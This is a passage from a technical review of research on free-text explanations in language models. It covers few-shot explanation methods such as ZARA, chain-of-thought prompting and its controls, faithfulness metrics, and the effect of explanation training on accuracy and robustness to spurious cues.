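1. A predictor learns to give the answer, improves through self-training, and labels all the unlabelled inputs.
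2. An explainer receives an input and its label, learns to write the explanation, and also improves through self-training.
3. A single joint model trains on the original examples and on the labels and explanations that the two teachers wrote, with more weight on those the teachers were confident about.

The final model works like WT5, so users don't need to run two networks. The main experiments used 100 labelled examples per class, which makes 200 to 500 per dataset, several times more than FEB allows. Averaged over e-SNLI, ComVE and ECQA, the separate and joint models compared as follows:

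| Training | Accuracy, separate | Accuracy, joint | BLEU, separate | BLEU, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels and explanations | 78.6 | 76.7 | 23.5 | 21.5 |
| 100 examples per class | 66.1 | 63.5 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| The same, with self-training | 69.0 | 68.1 | 22.5 | 15.1 |

The separate models were better on average even with all the labels, so scarcity isn't the only reason to split the task. But scarcity widened the gap in explanation scores from 2.0 to 3.8 BLEU points. Self-training widened it further because only the separate explainer benefited. Veerubhotla and colleagues think the explainer does better because its input includes the label, so the network can relate the label to the premise and hypothesis before writing the explanation.

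In one example, the premise is that a woman plays guitar for tips and the hypothesis is that lessons are there to learn. The joint model's explanation was "a woman can be a teacher and not be a teacher." The explainer's was that playing guitar doesn't mean someone is there to learn, which at least addresses the premise and hypothesis.

The final joint model kept most of this advantage. It averaged 69.3% accuracy and 20.7 BLEU, compared with 63.5% and 15.6 for a joint model trained on the labelled examples alone.

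BLEU is a poor measure of explanation quality here too. With 10 labelled examples per class, the two-teacher method was 49.6% accurate on ComVE, no better than guessing. Yet its explanations scored 15.55 BLEU, higher than the 14.53 of a fully supervised joint model with 86.2% accuracy. Evidently, a model can produce explanations that resemble the human references with very little understanding of the task. The paper has no human ratings that could show whether the explanations were any good.

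Veerubhotla and colleagues also wanted each explanation to depend on its label. They hid the label from the explainer and penalised it for still being confident about what to write:

L = −log p(e | x, y) − λ · H(e | x, label hidden)

H is the entropy of the words in the explanation, so subtracting it rewards uncertainty about what to write. The weight λ is only 0.0001.

They tested the effect by giving each model every possible label and counting the inputs for which it wrote a different explanation for each one. The share was 72.6% for a self-trained joint model, 78.4% for the two-teacher model without the penalty and 88.7% with it. They describe this as an improvement in faithfulness, but the test only requires the explanation to change with the label, so a model that could write a fluent defence of any label would score 100%. Simulatability, with a second model as the observer, rose only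 from 7.6 to 7.9 points on average when they added the penalty, while the fully supervised model scored 13.8.

### ZARA: checking explanations with an inference model

Self-training works better if the student learns only from the teacher's good output, which requires a way to recognise good output without labels. For *ZARA*, Chen, Yen and colleagues (2023) first asked people to judge the plausibility of FEB explanations for both right and wrong answers. On all four tasks, plausible explanations came with correct answers much more often than implausible ones did.

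The link has exceptions. For a question about someone who stayed on an object made for humans to relax in, the model answered "couch" and reasonably explained that a couch is such an object, but the expected answer was "bed". The raters' own opinions may also strengthen the link. In pilot studies for *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, the researchers found it hard to judge an explanation fairly when they disagreed with the answer.

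ZARA estimates plausibility by turning each answer and explanation into a natural language inference problem. For ComVE, the explanation is the premise, and it should contradict the hypothesis, which is the sentence the model called nonsensical. For example, "you can't drive a computer" should contradict a sentence about driving a computer to a gas station. For ECQA, the explanation should entail the statement that the chosen option answers the question. For e-SNLI, ZARA adds the explanation to the original premise and checks whether the predicted label still holds.

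Three existing inference models, trained on MultiNLI, score each problem, and ZARA averages their probabilities for the expected label. The whole procedure is:

1. Train a model on the 48 FEB examples.
2. Have it answer and explain 350 unlabelled examples.
3. Convert each result into an inference problem and keep those with a high enough score.
4. Train a new model on the 48 examples plus the ones that passed.

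The results that passed were more accurate than a random selection on every task and at every model size. Training on them changed accuracy, in percentage points, as follows:

| Model size | ComVE | SBIC | e-SNLI | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | +6.8 | +5.4 | +3.0 | −1.9 |
| Large | +5.9 | +3.6 | +1.2 | +0.4 |
| 3B | +4.7 | +4.4 | +2.1 | +4.1 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller models lost some of their commonsense knowledge during the extra training, which would hurt most on ECQA. The base model also answered more than half of the ECQA questions incorrectly, so it had fewer good examples to learn from. On e-SNLI, whether the base model improved depends on the baseline. ZARA raised UnifiedQA from 75.0% to 78.0%, but plain T5 of the same size had already scored 79.2% in the original FEB experiments.

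The gains in explanation quality are harder to establish, because the paper scores the final explanations with BERTScore. On ComVE, the 3B model's BERTScore rose by 4.9 points and its accuracy by 4.7. The ratio of BERTScore to accuracy barely changed, rising from 0.910 before ZARA to 0.917 after on ComVE and falling from 0.895 to 0.889 on ECQA. Most of the apparent improvement in explanations therefore again comes from more accurate answers.

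ZARA's checks may also give explanations high scores for the wrong reasons. On ComVE, an explanation that merely denies the nonsensical sentence contradicts it, so it should pass easily without giving a reason. On e-SNLI, the inference models see the original premise and hypothesis, and could often work out the label without the explanation. They learned to do this from MultiNLI's many labelled pairs, so the check partly reflects their own prediction of the label, based on far more supervision than 48 examples. Chen and colleagues found that the scores rose with human ratings most clearly on ComVE and SBIC. On e-SNLI, human ratings varied widely even among explanations in the top quarter of ZARA's scores.

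### Writing five explanations and keeping the best

A filter can also learn directly from human judgements, like the one *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration* describes for GPT-3's explanations. The researchers gave GPT-3 the correct label to explain, so the results don't show how well it would explain its own answers.

The researchers first found that the explanations in the prompt strongly affected how raters judged GPT-3's own. Each prompt contained 8 to 24 examples. When these came from the original datasets, raters preferred GPT-3's explanation to the human-written one 24.8% of the time on e-SNLI and 44.8% on CoS-E. When the researchers wrote the prompt explanations themselves, the figures rose to 40.7% and 78.9%. With the original CoS-E examples, GPT-3 had even copied a stock phrase from the dataset, "rivers flow trough valleys", including the misspelling.

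Even with good prompts, all three raters accepted GPT-3's explanation for only 46.3% of CommonsenseQA questions and 31.5% of inference pairs. The team then sampled four more explanations for each item. These were worse on average, but at least one of the five was acceptable for 79.5% of the questions and 51.2% of the pairs. GPT-3 could often generate a good explanation, but selecting it required another method.

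The filter was T0, a relative of T5 with about 3 billion parameters. It learned from crowdworkers' yes-or-no judgements of about 5,000 explanations per task. At test time it scored all five candidates, and the system kept the one with the highest score. The share of items for which all three raters accepted the chosen explanation, in per cent, was:

| How the explanation was chosen | CommonsenseQA | SNLI |
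|---|---|---|
| At random | 30.6 | 14.7 |
| The one GPT-3 considered most probable | 52.0 | 32.0 |
| Filter that saw only the explanation | 47.3 | 30.9 |
| Full filter | 59.9 | 38.7 |
| Perfect choice | 82.0 | 52.4 |

The full filter beat GPT-3's own probabilities by about 7 or 8 points, but much of the possible gain remained. A filter that never saw the question did nearly as well as GPT-3's probabilities, so raters' approval must depend partly on surface qualities. This is consistent with a separate analysis, in which acceptability correlated most strongly with grammar (0.31) and hardly at all with whether the explanation added new information (0.05).

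The method saves people from writing thousands of explanations, but they still have to judge thousands, which is far more human input than FEB's 48 examples. It also doesn't connect an explanation to GPT-3's own reasoning. The researchers found that GPT-3 was about as good at explaining answers it hadn't chosen as answers it had, and they advised against using its explanations in real applications until someone understands why.

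### Nineteen unfamiliar datasets

FEB tests a model on the same dataset it learned from. Yang and colleagues instead trained models on one dataset with explanations and tested them on 19 others. Nine of these were for natural language inference, six for checking claims against evidence, and four for finding invented content in machine-written summaries.

The team used T5-Large and OLMo-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, partly because the training data of both is public. This let them exclude test datasets that T5 had trained on. The explanations came from e-SNLI or e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset whose explanations GPT-3 wrote. The team varied the number of examples per label from 1 to 128, trained about 700 models, and compared these with models trained on the full datasets.

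T5's accuracy on the unfamiliar datasets changed little after the first few examples, probably because it had already learned inference tasks. Its best few-shot versions matched or beat fully trained ones. OLMo started badly but kept improving with more examples. It did badly at first partly because it had to write its answer and explanation as structured data with named fields, and it often failed to do so after only a few examples.

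For the human ratings, the team picked 13 models with similar accuracy and took 120 correct answers from each. Workers rated the explanations on the same four-point scale as in FEB. T5's explanations scored 67.9 out of 100 after training on 64 e-SNLI examples per label (192 in total) and 67.8 after training on the full dataset of about 549,000. OLMo's explanations got worse with more data, falling from 64.3 with 128 examples per label to 40.8 after training on all of e-SNLI. Yang and colleagues suspect that the long training made the model forget more general abilities.

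The quality of the examples had a less certain effect. Yang and colleagues used the acceptability model from *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration* to remove e-SNLI and e-FEVER examples with poor explanations before training. For T5 with 64 e-SNLI examples per label, this raised the human rating from 62.1 to 67.9. But this roughly 6-point gap could be chance, because each rating is based on 120 explanations. FEB's ratings, based on 360 explanations, had standard errors of around 2 points, which suggests about 3.5 points here. With 128 e-FEVER examples per label, filtered examples scored 61.1 and randomly chosen ones 62.3. Choosing diverse or ambiguous examples didn't reliably improve accuracy over random choice either.

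The choice of dataset mattered more. The table shows four of the models. F1 here is an average over labels, so rare labels count as much as common ones. F1 and Acceptability cover all 19 datasets, while the human ratings cover three, and all are out of 100:

| Model and training data | F1 | Acceptability | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, all of e-SNLI | 56.3 | 34.3 | 67.8 |
| T5, all of e-FEVER | 56.9 | 19.1 | 65.3 |
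| OLMo, 128 per label from e-SNLI | 55.7 | 30.3 | 64.3 |
| OLMo, 128 per label from e-FEVER | 63.2 | 30.7 | 63.9 |

The Acceptability score comes from the largest version of the same acceptability model, with 11 billion parameters. It needs no human-written reference, which is essential here because most of the 19 datasets have none. Its rank correlation with the human ratings was 0.48, compared with 0.39 for the best of the three other automatic scoring methods the team tried. A correlation of 0.48 is high enough to be useful for comparing large groups of explanations but too low for judging a single one.

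The score also seems to favour models trained on e-SNLI. The two T5 models are 15 points apart on this score, but 2.5 points apart when people judge them. The acceptability model was trained on explanations of SNLI pairs, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped the e-SNLI models.

Yang and colleagues also found that models with higher F1 tended to have higher Acceptability scores, and concluded that better answers go with better explanations. Their scoring method guarantees part of this result, because the acceptability model always receives the correct label, whatever the tested model answered. If the correct label is "entailment" and the tested model answers "neutral" with a sensible argument for it, the argument gets a low score because it doesn't support "entailment". A less accurate model will therefore have a lower Acceptability score even if its explanations fit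 its own answers.

The human ratings can't settle the question, because they cover only correct answers from models the team chose for their similar accuracy. Chen and colleagues' study for ZARA is better evidence, since its raters judged whether each explanation justified the model's own answer. But it compared right and wrong answers from the same model, so it doesn't show that a more accurate model explains its correct answers better. On three tasks in FEB, GPT-3 was less accurate than the 3B models, but people rated its explanations at least as highly.

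## Explanations in prompts and their effect on accuracy, 2022 to 2026

The models that Marasović and colleagues trained for FEB answered first and explained afterwards, so writing an explanation could not improve the answer. A prompted model can be made to explain first by changing the worked examples in its prompt, without any training. Several teams compared the options in 2022 and got conflicting results.

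### One prompt in three forms

Suppose a prompt contains one worked example, about a baker who fills 4 trays with 6 rolls each and sells 9 rolls. It then asks a new question, about a library that has 3 shelves of 8 books each and lends out 5. The worked example can end in three ways:

- **Answer only:** `15`
- **Explanation after the answer:** `15, because 4 trays of 6 make 24 rolls, and 24 − 9 = 15`
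- **Explanation before the answer:** `4 trays of 6 make 24 rolls, and 24 − 9 = 15. The answer is 15`

The model usually copies the form of the example. If the example gives only an answer, the model has to write "19" straight away. A language model does a fixed amount of computation for each word, so it must multiply and subtract within that amount, without writing down any intermediate steps.

When the explanation comes after the answer, the model also has to write "19" straight away, so its own explanation can't help it reach the answer. But the prompt includes the explanation about the baker, which shows how to solve such a problem and may change the model's answer.

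When the explanation comes before the answer, the model first writes that 3 shelves of 8 make 24 books. It then only has to subtract 5 from a number already in the text. But a mistake such as "3 shelves of 8 make 21" will probably carry over into the answer.

If D is the set of worked examples and D′ the same set with explanations, the three prompts draw the answer from

p(y | x, D),  p(y | x, D′)  and  p(y | x, e, D′)

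The difference between the first two shows what the model gains from reading explanations, and the difference between the last two shows roughly what it gains from writing its own before it answers.

### Chain of thought and its controls

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote prompts with eight maths examples that gave the reasoning before the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, these examples more than doubled the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 model and the largest version of Google's PaLM, which has 540 billion parameters. On problems that need only one step, accuracy rose very little or fell, and on CommonsenseQA the gains were minimal.

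Only models with around 100 billion parameters benefited from examples with reasoning. Most models below 10 billion did worse, because their reasoning was fluent but illogical. The choice of examples could also make a large difference. On a task that asks whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it, LaMDA, another Google model, scored 50.0% when the examples gave only answers. It scored 99.6% when they included reasoning written by one member of the team and 71.4% when another member wrote the reasoning.

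Two controls on GSM8K help narrow down why chain-of-thought prompting improves accuracy. In the first, the model gave its reasoning after the answer, and accuracy was about the same as with answers only. Seeing worked solutions in the prompt was therefore not enough, and the model had to write the steps before answering. In the second, the model wrote a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem, then answered. This didn't help either, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

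In the third control, the model wrote only an equation before the answer. This helped little on GSM8K but did help on easier problems. One problem asks for the total score of a player who gets 4 points in 20 minutes and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote "(4 + 20 * 0.25) = 6". The equation mixes up minutes and points, though by coincidence it actually equals 9, the right answer. When LaMDA reasoned in sentences, it calculated 5 points for the second period and 9 in total.

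At the time, explanations still usually came after answers. Wei and colleagues cite *Can Language Models Learn from Explanations in Context?* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) as an example. With this order, any gain in accuracy has to come from the model reading the explanations in the prompt. Accuracy barely rose on GSM8K, but it rose more on some other tasks.

### Smaller gains on questions about text

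Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, tested all three forms on questions about text from three datasets. The first, Synth, contains short artificial passages. A passage might state, among other facts, that Mary hangs out with Danielle and that Danielle is a student, and the question is who hangs out with a student. The second, AdvHotpot, contains questions that require information from two paragraphs, and adds two misleading paragraphs. The third is e-SNLI.

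The four models were OPT, GPT-3, InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 with further training on instructions) and its successor text-davinci-002. Each cell shows accuracy in per cent with answers only, with explanations after the answers, and with explanations before them:

| Model | Synth | AdvHotpot | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 40.5 / 40.2 / 29.6 | 49.7 / 43.3 / 52.6 | 44.0 / 43.4 / 39.3 |
| GPT-3 | 49.5 / 51.3 / 47.1 | 49.1 / 48.7 / 54.1 | 43.3 / 48.7 / 40.4 |
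| InstructGPT | 54.8 / 53.6 / 58.5 | 53.2 / 51.5 / 58.2 | 56.8 / 59.4 / 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 72.0 / 81.1 / 86.9 | 77.7 / 77.2 / 82.4 | 69.1 / 69.4 / 75.6 |

Explaining before answering helped all four models on AdvHotpot, where the answer depends on combining two facts. On e-SNLI it lowered accuracy for three of the four, with InstructGPT losing 15 points. Only text-davinci-002 gained on all three tasks, and Ye and Durrett could not say why, since OpenAI had not published how that model differed from InstructGPT.

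They attribute the conflict with earlier results to differences in the tasks. The largest earlier gains came from program-like problems, such as adding integers. Consistent with this explanation, Wei and colleagues themselves found only a minimal gain on CommonsenseQA.

On Synth, text-davinci-002 also gained 9 points when the explanations came after the answers. The gain must have come from the explanations in the prompt, because the model answered before writing its own. The prompt's explanations show which two sentences of the passage to combine, and the same method works for every new question. A maths problem needs new intermediate results each time, which may be why the same order had no effect on GSM8K.

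### Using false explanations to catch wrong answers

Ye and Durrett also checked whether the explanations were consistent, meaning that the answer follows from them, and factual, meaning that they agree with the passage. One AdvHotpot question asks for the number of chapters in a manga artist's most famous series. The passage gives 24 volumes for that series and 64 for another. InstructGPT's answer was 64, and its explanation, that the famous series has 64 chapters, was consistent but not factual.

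When InstructGPT answered before explaining on Synth, 95.2% of its explanations were consistent but only 51.6% were factual. In 89.6% of cases, either the explanation was factual and the answer right, or the explanation was false and the answer wrong.

A program can improve accuracy by checking the explanations a model gives after its answers. On Synth, the program went through InstructGPT's five most probable answers, rejected any whose explanation contained a sentence that wasn't in the passage, and took the first one left. Accuracy rose from 52.4% to 74.8%. But this check relies on Synth being simple, since a correct explanation there always consists of two sentences copied from the passage.

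For e-SNLI, Ye and Durrett had to use a rougher signal, the share of the explanation's words that also occur in the premise. They called this share v and used it to adjust the model's label probabilities p:

p̂ = softmax(W[p; v] + b)

The softmax function turns scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The method learns the weights W and b from up to 128 labelled examples. Accuracy rose from 59.4% to 68.5%, but the same method without v reached 65.4%, so the explanations account for only about 3 of the 9 percentage points gained.

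Even those 3 points may have little to do with whether the explanations are true, because label leakage could make the word overlap predict the label even when an explanation is unsound.

### Explanations by people, by the model itself and by another model

Language models can now write the explanations used in prompts. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) compared these with human explanations. It used six tasks, of which only ECQA and e-SNLI had human explanations. The other four were GSM8K; SNARKS, in which the model picks the sarcastic one of two nearly identical sentences; evaluating Boolean expressions such as "not ( True ) and ( True )"; and causal judgement, which asks how a typical person would answer a question about what caused something in a short story.

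The team tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-7B. Each prompt contained six worked examples, drawn from questions that the model had answered wrongly without examples. The explanations were written by humans, the model under test, GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini. The models that wrote explanations had access to the correct answers.

The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the four models and five runs. For "step by step", the prompt has no examples and simply asks the model to reason before it answers:

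| Task | No examples | Step by step | Six examples, answers only | Self-written | Human-written | By GPT-4o-mini | By o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 76.0 | 75.6 | 79.1 | 75.3 | 77.3 | 79.9 | 78.0 |
| e-SNLI | 59.3 | 59.1 | 72.4 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 70.1 | 60.8 |
| SNARKS | 56.6 | 75.2 | 58.7 | 55.6 | – | 80.1 | 81.4 |
| Boolean | 51.6 | 80.6 | 67.1 | 87.7 | – | 90.0 | 91.6 |
| Causal judgement | 58.7 | 64.8 | 61.9 | 65.0 | – | 65.0 | 65.4 |
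| GSM8K | 24.6 | 80.9 | 72.4 | 69.0 | – | 76.8 | 76.5 |

Self-written explanations led to lower accuracy than answers alone on ECQA, e-SNLI, SNARKS and GSM8K. They were still 2 points ahead on average, but only because they raised accuracy on Boolean expressions from 67.1% to 87.7%. Without that task, they would be 1.7 points behind. The drop on GSM8K came from one model, Llama-70B, which fell from 71.8% to 55.2%. The other three models gained slightly on average.

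GPT-4o-mini's explanations raised average accuracy by 8.4 points, mostly through gains of more than 20 points each on SNARKS and Boolean expressions. Explanations from o3-mini, a more expensive model that reasons at length before answering, were no better overall. Each model's explanations did better than the other's on three tasks.

Dhaini and colleagues conclude that explanations often help on "classification-style" tasks, by which they mean all their tasks except GSM8K. This is true of SNARKS and Boolean expressions, and to a lesser extent of causal judgement. But on ECQA and e-SNLI, prompts with the best explanations scored only 0.8 and 0.2 points higher than prompts with answers alone. The test sets contain 310 and 168 questions, so these differences could easily be chance.

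The low score for o3-mini's explanations on e-SNLI may be due to the instructions. For this task alone, the prompt required the explanation to be one sentence that didn't hint at the label. This prevents label leakage, but may also have produced explanations that didn't show how to get from the sentences to the label.

They also argue that smaller models gain more from explanations. But with randomly chosen examples and explanations written by GPT-4o-mini, Llama-70B gained 10.6 points on average, Llama-8B 10.3 and Mistral-7B 6.4.

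### What the comparison mixes together

The prompts with self-written explanations also differ from the others in their instruction, which asks for the answer before the explanation, even though their examples give the explanation first. In the prompts with explanations from humans, GPT-4o-mini or o3-mini, both the instruction and the examples put the explanation first.

In outputs printed in the paper, Llama-8B explained before answering for a Boolean expression, as in the examples, while Llama-70B answered before explaining for an ECQA question, as instructed. If these outputs are typical, self-written explanations may have done well on Boolean expressions and poorly on ECQA partly because of when the model explained rather than who wrote the examples.

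The answers-only baseline for GSM8K is also suspiciously high. Llama-8B scored 16.0% without examples, 82.5% with six examples and 82.1% when it reasoned step by step. A model is unlikely to learn that much arithmetic from six final answers. GSM8K's solutions include the reasoning steps, as Wei and colleagues note. If the prompts contained these full solutions, or if the model wrote out its working anyway, the baseline was already a form of explain-then-predict, which would explain why adding explanations changed so little.

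### Swapped and irrelevant explanations

Dhaini and colleagues tested whether the content of the explanations matters by keeping the six questions and answers but pairing each with a random explanation from the same dataset. Accuracy fell by an average of 10.2 points with GPT-4o-mini's explanations, 6.4 with o3-mini's, 5.2 with human ones and 3.8 with self-written ones. The models therefore used the content to some extent. The effect was strongest on e-SNLI, where accuracy fell by at least 5 points with every type of explanation. On SNARKS, swapping the self-written explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points, but the original explanations hadn't helped there.

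A harsher test took the explanations from a different task. Llama-70B was prompted with ECQA questions paired with explanations from e-SNLI. When then asked what sanctions did to a school's efforts to change, it wrote about a woman checking her baggage at an airport and picked "avoid" instead of the expected answer, "ignore".

The next table compares these prompts with the same six examples without explanations. The last column is the score with matching explanations minus the reported drop, assuming that the same model wrote both sets of explanations:

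| Task | Answers only | Matching explanations | Explanations from another task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean | 73.2 | 91.0 | 82.0 |
| SNARKS | 61.4 | 79.2 | 69.1 |
| Causal judgement | 62.6 | 63.4 | 60.5 |
| ECQA | 80.4 | 77.0 | 68.9 |
| e-SNLI | 73.7 | 74.3 | 63.0 |
| GSM8K | 76.5 | 70.4 | 66.9 |

On Boolean expressions and SNARKS, almost half of the accuracy gain remained even when the explanations were about an unrelated task. An explanation of why a sentence is sarcastic can't teach a model logic, but it does get the model to write something before it answers. In one printed output, Llama-8B was given only explanations about sarcasm and still worked through a Boolean expression correctly, one operator at a time. Much of the benefit on these two tasks therefore seems to come from explaining first. On ECQA and e-SNLI, where explaining first helped little, irrelevant explanations clearly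 lowered accuracy.

### Choosing examples by faithfulness

Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether faithful self-written explanations make better examples. They scored faithfulness with two automatic metrics and put the six highest-scoring examples in the prompt.

The first metric averages three checks:

1. The model writes questions based on the explanation, and the score is the share that the explanation can answer.
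2. The model rewrites the explanation to support a different answer, and the check is whether reading the new version changes the model's choice.
3. The model names the five most important words, and the check is whether it recognises that it can no longer answer once they are gone.

The second metric resembles the second check. The model edits its explanation as little as possible to support another answer, then answers the question using the edited version. The original explanation counts as faithful if the model switches to that other answer.

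Compared with choosing explanations at random, choosing the most faithful ones raised accuracy by an average of 1.0 point under the first metric and 0.9 under the second. Choosing the least faithful lowered it by 3.5 and 4.1 points, respectively. GSM8K has a large influence on these averages, which appear to give modest support for choosing faithful explanations. On the other five tasks, choosing the most faithful explanations under the second metric raised accuracy by 1.1 points, while choosing the least faithful raised it by 2.8.

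The metrics also disagreed about whether an explanation was faithful in 50.4% of cases, about as often as two coin flips would. The team converted the first metric's scores to a yes or no using a cut-off for each model and dataset, meant to select the top quarter of scores. But on GSM8K, at least 63% of Mistral-7B's explanations passed the cut-off, presumably because many scores were tied. A different cut-off would change the rate of disagreement, but two metrics that disagree this often can't both measure faithfulness well.

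Neither metric could show that these explanations described how the model had reached its answers, because both mainly test how the model responds when it reads an explanation. The examples came from questions that the model had got wrong, and the team had it write new explanations for the correct answers. These explanations can't be faithful in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, because they support answers that the model didn't give.

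### When an explanation raises accuracy

Explanations in a prompt help most when the model writes its explanation before the answer and the question takes several steps, as with maths problems, Boolean expressions and questions that combine two facts. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) reports that reasoning before answering improved accuracy on seven of eight tasks.

The number of steps a task takes matters more than whether it counts as classification. A Boolean expression has only two possible values, but finding the right one can take four or five operations. Judging whether one sentence entails another often takes a single step, and explaining first can introduce an error without making the question any easier. SNARKS doesn't fit this pattern well, since it seems to need only one judgement but gained more than 20 points. Perhaps it helps to describe each of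 the two sentences before comparing them.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that the answer is often fixed before the model writes its reasoning. Explaining first can therefore improve accuracy even if some answers don't depend on their explanations.

These results may not fully apply to current reasoning models. The four models that Dhaini and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and o3-mini, the only reasoning model in the study, wrote explanations but didn't answer the test questions. A reasoning model works through a problem before answering even if the examples in its prompt contain only answers, so it should already get most of the benefit that the older models got from explaining first. As a result, the large gains on Boolean expressions and SNARKS would probably shrink.

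Explanations could still give a reasoning model information it can't work out for itself, such as how a dataset's creators distinguish "neutral" from "contradiction". But on e-SNLI, where this information should matter most, human explanations added only 0.2 points for the older models. Explanations may also help little on easy tasks, since Wei and colleagues found only small improvements on problems where PaLM already scored 90% or more with answers alone.

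## What explaining does to accuracy and robustness in trained models, from 2022

Unlike putting explanations in a prompt, training on them changes a model's weights, so it can affect the model's answers even if the model writes its explanation last. Wiegreffe and colleagues had found that this training lowered T5-Base's accuracy on commonsense questions, but hardly at all on e-SNLI. Researchers later asked whether explaining always lowers accuracy.

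Researchers often speak of a trade-off between accuracy and explanation, but this can mean three things. The simplest is the change in accuracy when the same model trains on the same questions with explanations added:

accuracy cost = (accuracy after training on labels only) − (accuracy after training on labels and explanations)

One can also compare the explanations of two equally accurate models. If their accuracies differed, the model with better explanations might simply understand the task better. Training on explanations may also change how much a model relies on misleading cues, such as the link between "sleeping" and contradiction. Ordinary tests can miss this change because most of their questions contain the same cues as the training data.

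Learning to explain could reduce accuracy for several reasons. A small network may have too little capacity to learn both tasks well, in which case larger models should lose less accuracy. The explanation may also dominate the training loss, because it has many more tokens (words or parts of words) than the label and WT5's loss doesn't balance the two. Or the human explanations may be so poor that imitating them makes the model less accurate, which is easy to believe of CoS-E.

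### Highlights and sentences with the same model

Rancourt, Vondrlik and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Self-Rationalizing Models for Commonsense Reasoning*, compared free-text explanations with extractive ones. They trained T5-Base on three datasets to write the label alone, the label with highlighted words from the input, or the label with a free-text explanation. The training settings were otherwise the same. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

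| Training target | CoS-E v1.0 | CoS-E v1.11 | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 69.4 | 60.9 | 91.1 |
| Label and highlights | 60.6 | 51.2 | 90.1 |
| Label and free text | 65.1 | 56.8 | 91.0 |

Free-text explanations lowered accuracy by about 4 points on both versions of CoS-E and by 0.1 points on e-SNLI. These results are close to what Wiegreffe and colleagues found, so the loss on CoS-E is unlikely to be due to chance. Highlights lowered accuracy by 9 to 10 points on CoS-E and by 1 point on e-SNLI.

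It seems odd that copying words from the question would do more harm than writing a new sentence. Rancourt and colleagues suggest that producing highlights conflicts with T5's earlier training to write grammatical text. But CoS-E's highlights are mostly unbroken phrases, while e-SNLI's are scattered words, so this conflict should have hurt e-SNLI more. Perhaps it did, but e-SNLI's much larger training set made up for it. CoS-E's highlights also cover about half of the input, compared with a fifth in e-SNLI, so the models had far more to copy.

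The free-text explanations did little to make up for the lost accuracy. On CoS-E v1.0, 46.3% of them followed the pattern "X is the only Y that..." (for example, "bible is the only book that is a book"), compared with 4.2% of the training explanations.

### Measuring reliance on misleading cues

Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022), in *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested two sizes each of BART, T5 and GPT-2, from 140 to 774 million parameters. They used e-SNLI for natural language inference and ECQA for commonsense questions, and always put the label before the explanation. For ECQA, they mostly used only the part of the explanation that justifies the right answer.

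Ross and colleagues looked for misleading cues by finding words that occur with one label more often than chance would predict. For example, if a word appears in 900 inference examples and the three labels are equally common, each label should accompany it about 300 times, with a standard deviation of about 14. They counted a word as a cue if its count with a label was more than two standard deviations above the expected number. "Sleeping" was about 81 standard deviations above for contradiction. They also counted high overlap between the words of the premise and hypothesis as a cue for entailment.

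They then selected 333 "hard" test examples, whose cues all point to the wrong label, and 76 "easy" ones, whose cues point to the right label. The difference between a model's accuracy on the easy and hard examples indicates how much it relies on cues. They also used two inference datasets that other researchers had built to expose shortcuts. HANS tests for reliance on superficial sentence patterns, and CAD contains examples that people edited so that the correct label changed.

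With 1,000 training examples, explanations made the four BART and GPT-2 models 1.4 to 3.6 points more accurate on the hard inference examples. With 50,000, explanations made three of the four 1.4 to 2.3 points less accurate, while BART-Large showed no clear change. Explanations also made T5-Base less accurate on the hard examples at every training size from 2,500 upwards.

With 10,000 training examples, explanations lowered BART-Base's accuracy by 0.9 points on the full test set and 4.5 points on the hard examples. A developer who checked only the full test set would think that explaining barely reduced accuracy.

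However, the robustness tests sometimes gave conflicting results. GPT-2 Large gained 2 to 3 points on HANS at every training size, including those at which it lost accuracy on the hard examples. Across all experiments, the changes on HANS and CAD had a correlation of only 0.27. A model can therefore come to rely less on one shortcut and more on another.

For commonsense questions, the effects on robustness were mixed and mostly no larger than the variation between training runs. There may have been little effect to find, because the data contained only 43 cues, compared with 3,496 in the inference data. The strongest cue was only 3.5 standard deviations above chance, and with so many words to test, some would pass the threshold for a cue by luck.

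Explanations raised T5-Base's accuracy by 3.4 points when it trained on 1,000 of these questions, but made no clear difference when it trained on all 7,598. In Rancourt and colleagues' experiment, T5-Base had lost 4 points on five-choice questions from the same source. Explaining therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy on commonsense questions, even for a small model.

This could be because ECQA's explanations are better than CoS-E's, or because Ross and colleagues trained on every question twice, once with an explanation and once without. Their early results were worse without the label-only copies, and they suspect the models were overfitting to the explanations. This fits the idea that a long explanation dominates the loss, although the copies also gave the models more practice at labelling without explaining.

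Within a model family, the larger version usually gained more or lost less, as one would expect if capacity were the problem. But the largest model had only 774 million parameters, so the pattern may not continue in much larger models.

### Whether the content matters

Explanations might help only because they give the model more to learn, which would make the labels harder to memorise. To test this, Ross and colleagues paired each inference example with an explanation written for a different example. With 1,000 training examples, the original explanations raised BART-Large's accuracy by 1.1 points on the full test set and 2.0 points on the hard examples. The shuffled explanations lowered it by 0.6 and 2.5 points, respectively. The shuffled explanations did better only on HANS.

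Even relevant explanations could lower accuracy. With 1,000 ECQA questions, explanations of why the right answer is right raised BART-Large's accuracy by 2.2 points. Explanations of why the other choices are wrong lowered it by 4.1 points, and explanations that did both lowered it by 2.3.

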